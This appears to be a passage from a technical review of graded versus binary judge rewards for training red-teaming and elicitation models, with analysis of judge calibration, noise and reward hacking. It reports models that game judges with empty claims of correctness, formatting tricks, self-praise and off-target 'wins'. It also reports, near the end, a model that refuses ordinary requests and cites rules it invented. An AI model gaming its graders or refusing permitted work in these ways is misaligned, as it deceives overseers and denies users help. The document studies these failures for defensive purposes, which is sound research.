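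Inflated scores also affect the rules differently. If a judge adds two points to every score, the advantages computed from average scores stay the same, as long as the maximum doesn't cap any score, but a multiplicative formula can reverse a ranking. With *a*(*c* + *d*)/200, a response with scores of (2, 8, 8) gets a reward of 0.16, and one with (5, 3, 4) gets 0.175. After the judge adds two points to each score, the first gets 0.40 and the second 0.385. Standardization can't correct this because it happens after the formula has combined the scores.

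A constraint can also keep one aim from replacing another. The investigator maximizes its main reward while keeping a second measure within a limit, and the training algorithm raises a penalty whenever the investigator exceeds that limit. Zheng and colleagues found that methods with a constraint on gibberish did better than methods without one, though the methods also differed in how they rewarded variety. Their experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, as both investigator and target. In elicitation, a constraint could keep prompts on-topic without letting a prompt earn reward for relevance when it fails to elicit the behavior.

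### Why success with one reward does not rank the formats

Both graded and binary rewards can train an effective investigator. Bullwinkel and colleagues reached about 90 percent with graded scores, and Padmakumar and colleagues reached 85 percent on familiar goals with a binary reward. These figures aren't a fair comparison of the rewards, because the two teams used different targets, goals and final judges.

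The untrained NVIDIA model already succeeded on about a third of attempts at familiar goals, which could explain why the binary reward worked. At that rate, if every goal were equally difficult, under 4 percent of groups of eight attempts would lack a training signal.

Systems with closely related rewards can still produce different results. *SEMA* and the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues use similar ratings, and each trained a 14-billion-parameter investigator from the same base model. Against GPT-4.1, with the same classifier, *SEMA* scored 92.5 percent on one set of requests and 84.5 percent on another, while the newer method scored 90.0 and 91.0 percent. One important difference is that the *SEMA* investigator writes all its messages in advance, while the newer one reads each response before writing its next message. A design choice like this could explain a gap of several points between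 a graded and a binary system just as easily as the reward could.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also report only one training run for each investigator. Their repeated runs, with three seeds per version, tested changes to how they train the investigator and target together, and measured the safety of the resulting target. None replaced the graded reward with a binary one. A binary reward would be easy to test, because the early-stopping rule already turns the judge's score into a pass or fail at 0.9. But only three combinations of scores can exceed that mark, so an investigator trained this way might learn very little, and a fair test would need several pass marks.

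## Measurements of how judges use a scale

If a judge gives one response a 4 and another a 6, training favors the prompt that produced the 6, even if both responses show the behavior equally. The usefulness of a graded reward therefore depends on whether differences in score reflect differences in behavior. Four faults can make the scores misleading, and how much they harm training depends on whether the reward uses the scores directly or converts them to pass or fail.

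| Fault | Typical scores | Effect on a graded reward | Effect on a thresholded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform upward shift | Every score is two points too high | None within a group, unless scores reach the maximum | Lowers the pass mark by two points |
| Crowding at the top | Most responses get 9 or 10 | Many ties, and small gaps that random error can hide | Nearly every response passes |
| Crowding at both ends | Most responses get 1 or 10 | Works much like a binary reward, apart from rare middle scores | Little, if the extreme scores are correct |
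| Random variation | The same response gets 5, then 7 | Errors in every group, especially among similar responses | Errors mostly near the pass mark |

A uniform shift does no harm within a group because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean.

### Judges that agree on the order but not on the score

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays, but all the judges' correlations with human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56. A correlation stays the same if a judge adds 200 points to every essay, so it does not measure differences in harshness. Judged by correlation alone, the 12 judges would make similar graded rewards, but their pass/fail labels could differ greatly under a fixed pass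 mark.

A judge's scores can also change between versions. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a shift in all five, the largest of 133 points. If a provider replaced the judge during a training run, an investigator's pass rate could suddenly rise or fall sharply. A graded reward would be safer, as long as the same version scored every attempt in a group.

The appendix on judges in Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, shows how far apart the pass marks may need to be. Its judges rate from 0 to 10 how strongly a response manipulates its own evaluation instead of doing the task. For each judge, the researchers looked for a mark that would wrongly flag about 5 percent of honest responses. These are the results for 1,577 responses to coding problems:

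| Judge | Mark out of 10 | Honest responses flagged | Manipulative responses flagged | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 87.1% | 0.909 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 3.5% | 67.3% | 0.820 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 4.2% | 67.0% | 0.838 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 11.1% | 84.2% | 0.884 |

The paper lists the pass marks between 0 and 1, apparently after dividing the scores by 10. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a judge scores a random manipulative response above a random honest one, with ties counting as half. DeepSeek ranked responses better than Qwen3 or GLM did, but it flagged too many honest ones even with a pass mark of 10. A researcher might never notice this problem when using DeepSeek's scores as a graded reward, but would have to choose another judge to get a reliable pass mark.

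The right mark also depends on the task. Qwen3 needed a mark of 3 for coding and 7 for medical conversations. For biographies, it gave the maximum score to about a quarter of the honest responses, so no mark was high enough. No mark can separate responses that the judge doesn't distinguish. In the medical conversations, the mark of 7 kept false alarms to 3.2 percent but caught only 14.1 percent of the manipulative responses.

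Sunkavalli tested recalibrating each judge on a sample of essays with human scores. In the worst case, the share of wrong failures at a cutoff fell from 56 to 10 percent, and a false 133-point decline between judge versions almost disappeared. Calibrating on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. However, calibration did not resolve disagreements about which essays were better, which are the errors that matter for a graded reward.

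### Full credit for claiming to be correct

Recalibration can't restore differences between responses if the judge gave them all the maximum score. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, saw a judge do this when they trained models to answer science questions. They first trained one baseline model to imitate answers from a larger model, which had been given the rubric and told to maximize the rubric score. They then trained the baseline with GRPO on groups of eight responses. The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

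After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the average score was 0.8297, and all eight responses received full credit in 41.2 percent of the 512 groups. The rubric score provided no training signal in those groups, though other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could still differ. A pass mark would not have helped, because every response in them had the highest possible score.

Many of these responses claimed to contain what the question asked for without providing it. One response to a physics problem stated that it presented the full derivation and met the rubric's criteria, and the judge gave it full credit. Another model's response to the same problem included actual formulas and scored 0.648. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baseline model learned to make such claims from the answers it imitated, and that reinforcement learning then made them more common because the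 judge treated them as evidence.

To measure the inflation, the researchers regraded the responses:

1. A search for keywords and phrases flagged 3,082 of the 4,096 responses for claims of correctness or compliance with the rubric.
2. The same judge model graded the flagged responses again. Its new instructions told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met.
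3. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing from the response, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

The average score fell from 0.8297 to 0.4224 after the judge's regrading and to 0.4040 after the check on quotations. Since the other responses kept their original scores, the flagged ones lost about 0.57 on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the regrading, which combined a warning about empty claims with a demand for quotations, so it is unclear which of the two lowered scores more.

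In a comparison run that used the paper's own training method, regrading lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop is weak evidence that the stricter instructions don't lower the scores of genuine answers, because the search flagged only 1.7 percent of the run's responses. Even if regrading had reduced every flagged score from 1 to 0, the average would have dropped by only 0.017. Regrading a random sample of unflagged responses from both runs would be a fairer test.

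The inflation also occurred without the instruction to maximize the score. In another run, the larger model was asked only for complete answers, and the trained model learned to write outlines of what an answer should contain. Regrading these outlines lowered their average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Both runs used yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, so splitting a rubric into simple questions does not prevent scores from crowding at the top of the scale. The equivalent error for an investigator's judge would be to score a target response that promises to explain why red angers bulls, but never does, as highly as full agreement.

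### What a middle score means

Scores can also collect at both ends of a scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) had people rate questions that reviewers might ask about research papers. The annotators first used a 1-to-5 scale to rate how much thought each question required, whether evidence from the paper supported it, and whether it was grounded in the paper's content. After a quarter of the ratings were done, over 85 percent were either 1 or 5. The researchers then switched to yes-or-no labels to reduce ambiguity.

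One explanation is that the questions really did differ this sharply. A question may either cite a specific result or not, with little in between. The annotators may also have had no clear idea of what a 3 meant and avoided it. The number of ratings at each level can't distinguish these explanations, as a standard model of rating scales shows. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the model as

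$$P(\text{score} = k) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{m=1}^{k} (\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_m)\right)$$

Here θ is the ability of whoever produced the response, δ is the difficulty of the task, α is the severity of the rater, and τ_m is the threshold for moving up to level *m*. The sum is zero for the lowest score. A higher α makes every level harder to reach.

Suppose a scale has levels 0, 1 and 2, and θ − δ − α is zero, which puts the response exactly in the middle. If the two thresholds are −2 and 2, the response gets the middle score 79 percent of the time. If they are 2 and −2, it gets the middle score only 6 percent of the time and each extreme about 47 percent. A rater with the second pair of thresholds would produce scores crowded at both ends even if every response were moderate. Having several people rate the same responses would help show whether the crowding comes from the rater or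 the responses, because moderate responses would receive a mixture of the lowest and highest scores, while sharply different ones would each receive consistent scores.

Rare middle scores can still matter in training. If 15 percent of scores fell between the extremes, independently of one another, about 73 percent of groups of eight would contain at least one such score. Because standardization removes the size of a gap, a single 3 among seven 1s would get the same advantage as a 5 in its place. If a 3 means only that the judge was unsure, the investigator would learn to confuse the judge.

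The model also allows the thresholds to be unevenly spaced. The step from 3 to 5 might require a much larger change in the response than the step from 1 to 3, but group-relative advantages treat the two steps as equal. A thresholded score avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the levels.

Yes-or-no labels do not make a judge accurate, however. When Sharma and colleagues tested language models on their binary labels, GPT-5 agreed with the human annotators 53 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 agreed 32 percent of the time. Random guessing would average 50 percent, so GPT-4.1 probably had a consistent bias. A reward model trained on the human labels reached 72 percent.

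The annotators in the pilot were people, and language models may use scales differently. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which language-model judges favored middle scores and avoided extreme ones. This would shrink the score differences that a graded reward relies on, and few responses would reach a high pass mark.

The most relevant measurements for elicitation come from *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), whose judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly a model shows a behavior. The researchers labeled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and compared their scores with those of various judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so few transcripts, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the higher figure is 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also used these two models' mistakes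 to refine the judge's instructions, which probably gave both an advantage.

A uniform shift in scores doesn't change a rank correlation, so Gupta and colleagues also divided the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 agreed with the human labels most consistently in the low and high ranges. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where either the judge or the humans rated a transcript low and the other rated it high. This supports using the judge to separate clear failures from clear successes, as Bloom's success metric does, but offers less support for partial credit, which relies on the middle of the scale.

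A middling average can also hide large differences between individual responses. When Gupta and colleagues repeated each test scenario five times, scenarios with middling averages varied the most, and small differences in the conversation could raise or lower their scores. Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because scores near the ends of a scale have less room to vary. A prompt that averages 5 might therefore be more like the erratic investigator described earlier, which succeeds fully half the time, than the steady one.

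### Whether the range of the scale matters

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 people and six language models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Overall, the models agreed best with the people on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale, though the best scale varied by task. Both people and models could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers and not the number of levels.

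Li, Zhao and colleagues used a measure of agreement that falls if the models give consistently higher scores than people, even when both rank the items identically. The advantage of the 0-to-5 scale could therefore come from a smaller consistent gap between model and human scores, which would help a thresholded score but not a graded reward.

When the same model scored the same items on different scales, its scores were consistent for fairly objective tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but much less consistent for open-ended ones, such as judging the quality of a summary. Judging vague behaviors like flattery seems closer to the open-ended tasks, so changing the scale of a graded reward might change which responses a judge scores higher.

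### Scores that change when the judge grades again

How often a judge repeats its own score varies by task and by judge. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with factual lists as answers, a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models, five times each, and gave between 86 and 90 percent of them the same score every time. In Bloom's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score for a transcript, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably on some behaviors. GPT-5's scores also varied more when their average was higher, which could make it unreliable near a high pass mark.

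Even fairly repeatable scores can produce unstable rankings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge graded eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. The three scores were identical for 68.6 percent of the versions, but the same version, or the same set of tied versions, ranked first all three times for only 41 percent of the tables. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

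This is close to what GRPO asks of a judge, since it also compares several attempts at one task. Such attempts are often similar, so a small error can change their order. The usual measure of reliability can hide this problem because it is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of real differences}}{\text{variance of real differences} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

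A judge's reliability depends on how much the responses it scores vary in quality, as well as on the size of its errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge's reliability is 0.8 on a varied set of responses whose real quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, but 0.2 within a group of similar attempts, where the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5. For this reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects to treating low reliability as a sign that a model is fundamentally unsuited to judging, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does. The same caution applies to Bloom's correlation of 0.86, because the 40 transcripts came from across the whole range of scores.

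*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured random variation by having two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Measurement error made up about 23 percent of the variance for GPT-4.1-mini and 42 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The paper concludes that a single 8 and a single 9 do not reliably indicate a difference in quality. Error could make up a larger share of the variance in a graded reward, because much of the real variation was between questions and GRPO only compares attempts at the same task.

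A pass mark filters out much of this noise. Suppose all eight responses in a group deserve a 5, and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. With unrounded graded scores, every such group produces an update from noise alone. With a pass mark of 7, each response has about a 2 percent chance of passing by mistake, so only about 17 percent of groups produce an update. But if the responses deserve a 6.5, each has about a 31 percent chance of passing, and about 95 percent of groups produce a random update even with the pass mark.

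Averaging four independent grades halves the standard deviation of the random variation in a score. But Sunkavalli found that repeated grading made scores more stable without making them as accurate as a second trained human's. Much of the variation came from the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Setting it to zero would make most scores repeatable but would not remove a consistent bias, such as one toward confident prose.

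### Written anchors and separate criteria

A natural way to fix vague levels is to write an anchor for each one, describing what a response must contain to earn that score. For the matador question, a 3 might mean that the target calls the claim debated, and a 6 that it agrees with the claim but qualifies it. Middle scores then have a definite meaning that a person can check.

Anchors don't guarantee that judges will use the scale alike. Wong and colleagues described the scores 0, 3, 5, 7 and 10 in their instructions, but the marks their judges needed still ranged from 1 to 10. Every judge had the anchors, so the results don't show how much more these marks might have varied without them. The anchors also used phrases such as "minor elements" and "little genuine attempt", which judges could interpret very differently.

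Anchors can also be too broad to explain individual scores. The rubric in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) has a 0-to-100 scale but anchors only five ranges of about 20 points each. If nothing else defines the scale, a judge has no stated reason to give one response a 62 and another a 79. GRPO would still favor the response that scored 79, so it might be better to use only the five anchored levels as rewards.

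Judges can also score several criteria separately, but an overall impression may influence every answer. Sunkavalli found that asking about each criterion in a separate call halved this effect. Averaging the scores does not remove errors that the criteria share. The judge that Wang and colleagues used during training answered all the criteria in a single reply without explanations, so one misleading claim could have raised several scores at once.

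## Audits of what rewarded transcripts contain

Training makes an investigator repeat whatever earned a high score, including responses that the judge scored wrongly. The reward rises whether the target shows the behavior more often or the judge makes the same mistake more often. To tell the difference, someone has to read the rewarded transcripts or score them with a check not used in training.

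Reward hacking in elicitation can take three forms. The table shows how each applies to the matador rubric, with a judge that scores from 1 to 10 and a pass mark of 7.

| What the investigator learns to elicit | Matador example | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A response that reliably earns partial credit | The target calls the claim debated and scores 3 every time | 0.3 | 0 |
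| A near miss that crosses a lenient pass mark | The target blames both color and movement, and the judge gives it a 7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| A different behavior that the judge mistakes for the requested one | The target writes a story about a bull that hates red | Up to 1 | 1 if the score is at least 7 |

Only a graded reward can train an investigator to settle for partial credit, like the steady investigator that always meets four of six criteria. A loose rubric or a judge's error can lead either format to reward near misses and mistaken behaviors.

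### Settling for the easy part of a reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw a mild version of this when they trained small models on school math problems. The reward had one part for a correct answer and another for using the required format, which is much easier to learn. A 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1 percent accuracy with standard training and 56.2 percent with their method, although their method made it follow the format slightly less well. They regard the excessive focus on format as reward hacking, even though a model can't cheat on either part separately.

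An investigator could similarly earn reward by keeping the target on topic without eliciting the behavior. A binary reward that requires both would remove this incentive, but the investigator could still neglect difficult behaviors. On a harder set of math problems with a single rule-based reward, standard training raised accuracy on the easiest fifth of questions from 87.0 to 87.9 percent between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2 to 14.3 percent. These changes are small, but an average success rate would not show them.

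### Near misses and role-play

The near miss in the table resembles a real transcript. Li and colleagues print, as an example of an elicited hallucination, a response that one of their investigators drew from the target for the matador rubric. The response attributes the bull's charge to both the movement and the color of the cape. Counting it as a hallucination is defensible under a rubric that requires only that the response support the misconception, but a judge using a stricter rubric could have rejected it because it also names movement, the true cause.

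Another of their examples is harder to accept. The misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target described the transformation in reply. The response supports the claim if read literally, but the target may just have been continuing a fictional story.

The same problem affects their rubrics about psychological disorders. Several of the printed prompts ask the target to rewrite a passage from the perspective of someone who can't throw things away. A target that complies will produce text showing the trait, but only because it followed a writing instruction. Li and colleagues don't report how many successes involve role-play, so readers can't adjust the success rates of 85 and 81 percent for it.

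The researchers acknowledge some reward hacking against their judges. They also note that their grader for measuring success on harmful requests produces some false positives, and that they kept it to allow comparison with other work.

The training reward for those requests measured how likely the target was to begin its response with a particular sentence of agreement, but a target can begin that way without providing anything harmful. Li and colleagues therefore added a judge that rates the harmfulness of the whole response from 1 to 10. The judge's instructions include examples of responses that begin with agreement but deserve only a 2. The paper has no comparison run without this judge, so it is unclear how much reward hacking the judge prevented.

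In its September 2025 project on dangerous requests, Transluce found existing harmfulness graders too exploitable for training, because a response could pass by giving historical information. Such a grader might still work well enough for an ordinary evaluation, where few responses do this. During training, however, the investigator would learn to elicit more of these responses, since a target will discuss the history of a dangerous subject more readily than it will help with the request.

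### Wins for the wrong objective

The most direct audit of a trained attacker comes from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where Liu, Kemik and colleagues test the guardrails around language models used in financial services. In each of 50 training rounds, their attacker writes 12 prompts for each of four goals. For many of these goals the judge is a language model, which gives the target's response a compliance score *c* between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the target fully complied with the bank's policy. The attacker's reward is

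$$r = 1 - c$$

but an attempt counts as a win only if *c* is below 0.25. A response with a compliance score of 0.6 therefore earns a reward of 0.4 without counting as a win. Liu, Kemik and colleagues keep the graded score in training because it separates partial engagement from a clear refusal when neither is a win. This preserves variation within groups, and the software drops any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. It also drops attempts in which the target or the judge failed for technical reasons, so a crash does not count as either a win or a loss.

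The strict threshold stops partial engagement from counting as a win, but it cannot exclude a response that the judge scores confidently for the wrong reason. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to make the target provide a chocolate cake recipe, but the target reveals someone's email address and phone number instead. This is a serious failure, and a judge might count it as a win even though the response contains no recipe.

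The researchers looked for wins in which the judge, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, seemed from its written explanation to have credited something other than the selected goal. They found 274. One author compared each response with its goal and success criterion and concluded that all 274 had missed the selected goal. A second model, TypeSafe's Jev, rejected 223 of them, or 81.4 percent.

The judge's error rate cannot be calculated from these numbers. The researchers chose the 274 cases because they already suspected errors, so finding that all of them were wrong does not show how many of the other wins were false. The search could also have missed false wins with convincing explanations. Only one person reviewed the cases, so it is unknown how often a second reviewer would have disagreed.

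Jev's verdicts on the larger collection of stored responses don't establish the share of false wins either. Jev rejected 33.5 percent of the breaks that Opus had credited, but some of these rejections may be mistakes. If Jev catches 81.4 percent of all false wins, as it did in the selected set, the share of false wins could be anywhere from zero to about 41 percent.

The graded reward would have given the attacker little protection from such errors. Suppose one of 12 attempts is a false win with a compliance score of 0.2, and the other 11 receive no reward. With the bank's constant of 0.1 in the denominator, the false win gets an advantage of 2.28, compared with 2.44 under a binary reward.

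False wins can also affect which goals the attacker sees next. The bank's system makes less specific goals available as wins accumulate, and it may generate a goal again after an off-target win. However, Liu, Kemik and colleagues caution that a judge's error doesn't prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. They did not repeat the training with a corrected judge, which would have helped show whether the attacker had.

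### Wrong answers that a binary judge accepts

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied what happens when training exploits a judge's errors. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with a judge's yes-or-no verdict as the only reward. Some judges accept worthless answers as correct, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A rule-based checker recorded whether each answer was really correct but did not affect the reward.

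On its own, the model almost never produced any of the 14 known patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in a preliminary round of training, at rates of 0.3 to 4 percent per pattern. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of responses that used it and passed despite being wrong rose by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs but in none of the three runs without planted patterns.

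Before each run, the researchers calculated every pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here *N* is the number of responses per step (256 in these runs), p̂ is the share of responses that use the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six. A pattern that the judge accepts less often can take over first if the model produces it more often.

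This calculation also applies to near misses in elicitation. Suppose an investigator makes 1,024 attempts per step, and 20 percent of the responses discuss the topic without showing the behavior. If the judge passes 2 percent of these, they receive about four rewards per step. If only 0.1 percent of attempts succeed, real successes receive about one reward per step.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. If a judge accepts a share *q* of the eight responses in a group, the advantage of each accepted response is

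$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. (The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may explain part of the difference in exploitation.)

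A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether training would exploit it. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate, and the model it was built from was 93.3 percent accurate. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one run. Accuracy depends on the answers in the test set, which may include few of the bad answers that training would make common.

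### Graded scores that rise while performance falls

Graded judges can make the same kind of mistake. In another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, a judge that could see the correct answer scored answers to math problems from 1 to 5, and this score replaced the exact check for correctness. Under standard training, the judge's scores rose sharply, but true accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to add excessive brackets and HTML tags, which misled the judge.

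| Training | Accuracy, 0.5-billion model | Accuracy, 1.5-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge's score, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge's score, penalty for drifting from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge's score, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Exact check, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

The larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems while its training reward improved. Training with the exact check worked much better, but the exact check was also far more accurate than the judge, so this result doesn't show that a binary reward beats a 1-to-5 scale. A yes-or-no verdict from the same judge would have been a fairer comparison.

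Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in the reward so that they could see when hacking began. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge checked for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the response itself. The reward was

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

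where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The bonus is large, since the researchers treated any unbiased score above 0.5 as a successful response. They tried four biases on each of two tasks, instruction following and health questions, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Hacking developed in six of the eight cases.

| Task and planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Test score after biased training | Test score after unbiased training |
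|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions, particular format | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Health, tone | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

On both tasks, the bias that appeared last did the most damage. The reward was unsafe even if transcripts checked after 200 steps contained no self-praise.

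The biases that appeared early tended to accompany good responses from the start, so training reinforced the irrelevant features along with the useful content. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests a risk for elicitation. If successful responses are usually long and detailed, for example, an investigator could soon learn to elicit length and detail without the behavior.

Training can reinforce a judge's bias even if nobody planted it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large model as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then used the small judges' scores as the reward for training models to answer general user requests. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum of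 9 from them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics also didn't stop models trained against it from learning to exploit it. The gold-standard judge wrote a rubric for each request, which raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

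### Whether a binary reward is safer

Binary rewards remove the incentive to settle for partial credit, but they give full reward to every false positive. The safer format depends on whether the judge's errors are usually moderate or extreme.

Suppose a group of eight contains six refusals, one near miss that deserves 0.5, and one off-target response that deserves 0. The pass mark is 0.7, and the judge misscores only the off-target response. The table shows the advantages if the judge overrates that response completely or only partly.

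| Judge's score for the off-target response | Graded: off-target | Graded: near miss | Binary: off-target | Binary: near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | +1.73 | +1.73 | none | none |

If the judge gives the off-target response full marks, the binary reward is worse. It encourages that response slightly more than the graded reward does and discourages the near miss, the only response that came close to the behavior. If the judge gives the off-target response half marks, the binary reward is safer because the group produces no update, while the graded reward encourages the off-target response as strongly as the near miss.

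Moderate errors can therefore do more harm under a graded reward, even though each one receives a smaller reward. They are also likely to be more common at the start of training, when most responses are failures and the judge is comparing poor responses. But training favors whatever raises the score, so a moderate error may grow into an extreme one. The trained models that reached 9 out of 9 had exploited the whole scale, so their responses would have passed at any threshold.

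Models can also exploit judges that make a simpler decision. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges that only chose the better of two responses, and rewarded each response by the share of comparisons it won against others in its group. The model trained with a non-reasoning judge of this kind again exploited the judge. The final reward was still graded, since a response could win some comparisons and lose others, but each verdict was binary.

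Chen, Asai and colleagues' experiment on false statements remains the best evidence that a binary reward can be harder to exploit, although its two rewards also used different verification methods. None of these audits trained the same model with the same judge under both reward formats and then compared the rewarded transcripts.

### Making credit depend on the requested behavior

A gating criterion gives a response no reward unless it meets an essential condition, however well it scores on the other criteria. Multiplying the scores has a similar effect when the essential criterion's score is zero. For the matador rubric, the gate might require the target to assert the misconception in its own voice, which would exclude both the story and the accurate correction.

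The bank uses a gate in a task where the attacker must write text containing a given piece of personal data that a detector fails to notice. Leaving out the data would be an easy way to avoid detection, so the reward treats any text without it as a failure. Liu, Kemik and colleagues tested several ways of checking for the data on 800 pairs of texts and values:

| Checker | Missed data that was present | Accepted text without the data |
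|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

A checker that accepts invalid attempts leaves the shortcut available, and one that rejects valid attempts removes successes the attacker could have learned from. The bank has no measurements of how any of these checkers affects training.

Checking whether a response shows a particular behavior is harder. Some of the bank's judges already veto wins that come from an unrelated failure, but the judge that made the original mistake also applies the veto. Jev's 223 correct rejections suggest that a separate model is more promising. It is unclear how often such a model would wrongly reject wins, because some of Jev's other rejections may have been mistakes.

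A strict gate can also bring back silent groups, which may be why the half-marks rule that Burzyński and colleagues tested did so badly. A researcher could avoid this by gating on whether the response attempts the right behavior and giving partial credit for how fully it succeeds.

Blocking individual exploits as they appear seems to help very little. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one of the known patterns, and in every run the model still exploited either the pattern that had originally taken over or a different one. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original pattern, it delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps.

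Choosing a judge that rarely accepts bad answers worked better. One small judge, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and none of six training runs exploited it. Larger judges were not reliably stricter. A 35-billion-parameter judge released in 2026 accepted the single brace on 84.7 percent of problems, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same year accepted each pattern on at most 1.5 percent. However, it may be harder to make an elicitation judge this strict, because it lacks the correct answer that a math judge can compare with.

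Researchers can use the exposure calculation to test a judge before training. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 responses from the starting model for each set of problems, about 5 percent of the number in one training run. A researcher could collect a similar sample of an investigator's transcripts, identify the common kinds of failure, and measure how often the judge passes each one. This would find only the kinds of failure the investigator already elicits.

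### When a second judge makes the same mistake

A held-out judge, which scores transcripts but never supplies the reward, can reveal hacking that the training judge misses. With the non-reasoning judges, the gold-standard judge revealed hacking because its scores fell as the training reward rose. But a second experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues shows that this check can fail badly.

In that experiment, the small judges learned to reason before scoring by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Models trained against them received high scores from both the small judges and the gold-standard judge, so they appeared to have improved. When the researchers read 100 responses from one of these models, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, cited rules it had invented, and praised its own refusal.

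The shared reasoning might explain why the gold-standard judge made the same mistake, but it does not explain the result from GPT-4.1, a third judge that had no part in training. On a creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's responses to a baseline system's 89.6 percent of the time, which ranked the model above Gemini 2.5, at 85.2 percent. The researchers also rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target the trick, but this did not work.

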